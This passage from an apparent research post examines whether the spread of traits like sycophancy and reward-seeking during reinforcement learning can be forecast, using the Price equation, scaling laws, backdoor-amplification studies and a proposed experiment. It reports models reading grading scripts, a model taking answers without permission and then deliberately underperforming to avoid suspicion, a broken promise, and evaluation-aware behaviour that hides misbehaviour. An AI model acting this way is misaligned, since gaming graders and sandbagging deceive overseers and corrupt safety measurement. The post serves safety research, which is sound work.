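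Even when training clearly encourages reward-seeking, the size of the effect varies. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward. On one feature of coding style, the average shift in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

### Equations for how traits spread

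Evolutionary biologists have an exact formula for how selection changes the average of a trait, called the Price equation. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the same formula for reinforcement learning. Give each possible answer a trait score, for example 1 if it is sycophantic and 0 if it isn't. Let ω be the answer's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. Then

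change in the average trait score = Cov(ω, trait score)

where Cov is the covariance under the old model, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together.

Multiplying each old probability by ω gives the new one, so the new average trait score is the old model's average of ω times the trait score. Subtracting the old average gives the covariance of ω and the trait score, because ω averages 1 under the old model.

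Suppose 20% of a model's answers are sycophantic, and an update multiplies the probability of each sycophantic answer by ω = 1.4 and that of every other answer by ω = 0.9. The average of ω is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the probabilities still sum to 1. If the trait score is 1 for sycophantic answers and 0 for others, the average of ω times the score is 0.28. The covariance is therefore 0.28 − 0.20 = 0.08, and sycophancy rises from 20% to 28%. This can happen even if the reward isn't defined in terms of sycophancy, as long as training tends to reinforce sycophantic answers.

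Soubki and colleagues tested this on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, which answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each training prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestions were right, from 10% to 90%, and trained three models at each level for 100 updates. Every five updates they measured how much a wrong suggestion swayed the model.

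The equation closely fit the measured changes. When the training suggestions were right at least half the time, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. Following suggestions was presumably a useful shortcut during training, since a random guess among four options is right only a quarter of the time.

The result explains how a trait can spread without being rewarded, but the equation cannot predict that spread, because computing ω requires the updated model. The equation holds for any update, so the close match confirms that the sampling was accurate enough.

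The equation can serve as a forecasting law only if we know in advance how training will change the probabilities. The simplest assumption is that every update multiplies the odds of the trait by the same factor. The log odds then rise in a straight line, and the rate follows an S-shaped curve. In the example below, the rate starts at 0.1% and the log odds rise by 0.02 per step.

| Step | Log odds | Rate of the trait |
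|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.9 | 0.1% |
| 100 | −4.9 | 0.7% |
| 200 | −2.9 | 5% |
| 300 | −0.9 | 29% |
| 400 | 1.1 | 75% |
| 500 | 3.1 | 96% |

The disposition grows gradually in this run, but a developer who watched only the percentage would see hardly any change for 100 steps and then see the disposition become dominant between steps 200 and 400. Plotting log odds would let the developer predict this from the first 100 steps, if the slope stayed constant and there were enough samples to measure rates below 1%.

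The slope is unlikely to stay constant, because what training favours changes as the model improves. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a given amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

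The framework is meant to explain why a trait's rate changes, so that developers can intervene on the cause. It does not yet provide a fitted curve with constants that carry over to new runs, and its prediction about varied training gives only the direction of the change, not its size. But knowing the separate pressures could help forecasters judge when a trend is about to change, which they cannot do by fitting a curve to past rates.

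An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, proposes a scaling law, but only for a simulation. In the simulation, a model either reasons about the reward or doesn't on each attempt at a task. It has a separate skill for each approach, and a skill improves faster the more often the model uses that approach. Practice in one environment also helps somewhat in similar ones.

With a single environment, reward-seeking can become dominant if it works better than the ordinary skills from the start or if the model gets better at it faster. With many environments, it gains a further advantage if it transfers between them at least as well as the ordinary skills do. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to become dominant. The boundary between cases where it becomes dominant and cases where it doesn't is nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

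Suppose, using invented figures, that reward-seeking needs ten times as many environments to win when its starting probability is a hundred times lower. If it needs 10 environments when it starts at 1 in 100, it needs 100 when it starts at 1 in 10,000. The law would be smooth, but it would predict where the outcome changes abruptly, since a run would end with a reward-seeking model only if it had enough environments for the starting probability.

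The post describes its assumptions as strong and unrealistic. For example, it assumes that ordinary improvement at a task does not make a model any more skilled when it reasons about reward. Nobody had estimated the constants from a real model, and the post proposes experiments on simple models that would measure them. Its agreement with the later framework on varied training is not independent support, because van der Weij commented on drafts of the post.

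The starting model matters in these equations because training can reinforce only what the model already does at least occasionally. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls one result "rich-get-richer" dynamics. Two models given identical training could therefore end up with different dispositions because one started with slightly more of a trait, so a forecaster would have to measure the trait while it was still rare.

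### Evidence of sudden shifts

The best-known evidence against smooth trends comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained agents with flawed rewards in four simulated environments and varied the agents' capability, for example by changing network size or training length. More capable agents often got more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases, behaviour changed qualitatively once capability passed a threshold, and true reward fell sharply.

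In one traffic simulation, the proxy was the average speed of the cars and the true goal was a short commute. Larger networks learned to hold back cars waiting to join a motorway. Traffic already on the motorway then moved faster, but the waiting cars made the average commute much longer.

These results are a problem for the reply that holding the target fixed is enough, since the flawed reward stayed the same as the agents became more capable. They are less of a problem for the claim that averages change smoothly, because each transition occurred in one environment with one reward. Thresholds in hundreds of different environments might average out, as jumps in gold reward on single questions do, but that depends on how much the environments have in common.

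More recently, *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) studied language models in which an attacker plants a hidden behaviour during supervised fine-tuning. The models learn to consult an outside tool that the attacker controls and that can supply correct answers. After fine-tuning, the behaviour appeared at most 0.2% of the time. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it appeared in 40 to 98% of cases on inputs like those in training and 13 to 30% on others.

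A rise from 0.2% to 98% is a change of about 10 in log odds, the same as over the 500 steps in the invented example, so it can look abrupt even if the log odds rose steadily. Measurements before and after training cannot show whether the rise was steady. These measurements do show that a trait can be nearly absent in an ordinary safety test and dominant by the end of the next training stage, even if the data and reward stay the same throughout that stage.

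Separate runs can also diverge. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small Qwen3.5 model 60 times from the same starting point, with the same prompts in the same order. The finished models described themselves very differently, and one claimed to be the "Guardian Angel of China". Zhong calls this mostly a toy project, and it is an extreme case because the model chose its own rewards, so the target could change during training. Runs with a fixed grader might diverge less, but confirming that would require repeated runs.

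### Models that game the measurement

Gao and colleagues warn about policies that can manipulate their proxy, and this warning applies to any forecast from a fitted curve. If alpha and beta were fitted to behaviour from before the manipulation, they would contain no information about it.

Newer models show some of the necessary abilities. Højmark and colleagues report that checkpoints from the o3 run looked for and read grading scripts in up to a third of samples on some tests. They also describe an incident from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos, in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

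Manipulation could invalidate the gold-reward law without causing a visible break. Suppose manipulated answers are no better than the initial policy's, so their gold reward is zero. Suppose also that their share grows as in the table of log odds, while all other answers still follow the original formula. Manipulation then reduces the average gain by less than 1% after 100 steps and by 5% after 200, which a forecaster could easily mistake for noise or a slightly higher beta. By step 500, it has removed 96% of the gain.

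A model that recognizes tests causes a similar problem for measurements of dispositions. OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of being evaluated has already affected alignment test results. If recognition becomes more common during training, the measured curve combines the change in recognition with any change in the disposition. The figures below are invented and describe a model that behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test.

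| Stage | Misbehaves if it sees no test | Recognizes the test | Measured misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 12% |
| 3 | 30% | 70% | 9% |
| 4 | 40% | 90% | 4% |

The measured rate rises and then falls smoothly, so a forecaster would probably expect it to keep falling, even though the true tendency has quadrupled. A curve can therefore fit the measured rate well and still mislead the forecaster about the true tendency.

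Tests for reward-seeking are especially unreliable when the model recognizes them as tests, because a reward-seeking model has an incentive to hide that it is one. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's and the user's preferences as a test and chose the user's. Højmark and colleagues used fine-tuning to put the beliefs into the model partly because a preference stated in the prompt is easy to recognize as part of a test. But fine-tuning doesn't disguise the task itself. In another transcript, the late o3 checkpoint raised the possibility that its environment was testing it for honesty, then broke its promise.

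### An experiment that could test a dispositional law

A convincing test would train one model on a fixed set of environments with a fixed grader. Researchers would save about 30 checkpoints during training and measure the same trait at each, such as how far the model sides with its grader against its developers. They would repeat the run with at least five random seeds. If runs with the same setup ended with very different levels of the trait, a formula could describe each run afterwards but could not forecast a new one.

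With one feature and one pair of authorities, the contrastive method needs two fine-tuned copies per checkpoint, or 300 copies for five runs. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned 144 for their coding-style tests, so this project would be larger but not unreasonable, especially with a small model.

The early checkpoints would need the most sampling. If a behaviour occurs half the time, 300 samples estimate its log odds with a standard error of about 0.12. If it occurs 1% of the time, the same precision requires about 7,600. Importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues used for rare harmful answers, might reduce this number.

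Researchers should publish their predictions before measuring the outcomes. For example, they could fit several formulas to the first ten checkpoints and use them to predict the other twenty. The formulas should include a straight line in log odds, a curve that levels off, and the assumption that nothing changes further. Researchers should also leave half of the test situations out of the fit, to check that the formula describes a broad tendency rather than behavior specific to a few tasks.

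At every checkpoint, the researchers would need to measure how often the model recognizes the test. They could compare its behaviour in artificial scenarios with its behaviour in replayed conversations, which Williams and colleagues found much harder to tell from real use. If the gap between the two grew during training, they could not assume that the curve from the artificial scenarios described the model's behaviour in real use.

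To test transfer, researchers could repeat the experiment with 4, 16, 64 and 256 environments while keeping the total computation the same. They would fit the constants to the three smaller sets and use them to predict the result with 256. They could also use fine-tuning to set the starting rate of reward-seeking to several known values, which would test whether the boundary in *Physics of RL* exists in a real model.

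Finally, a developer could test whether the law holds across model generations by publishing a forecast for its next model before training begins. If the forecast failed, the developer could look for the cause by training small models with the old and new recipes, changing one component at a time, such as the teacher model or the grader.
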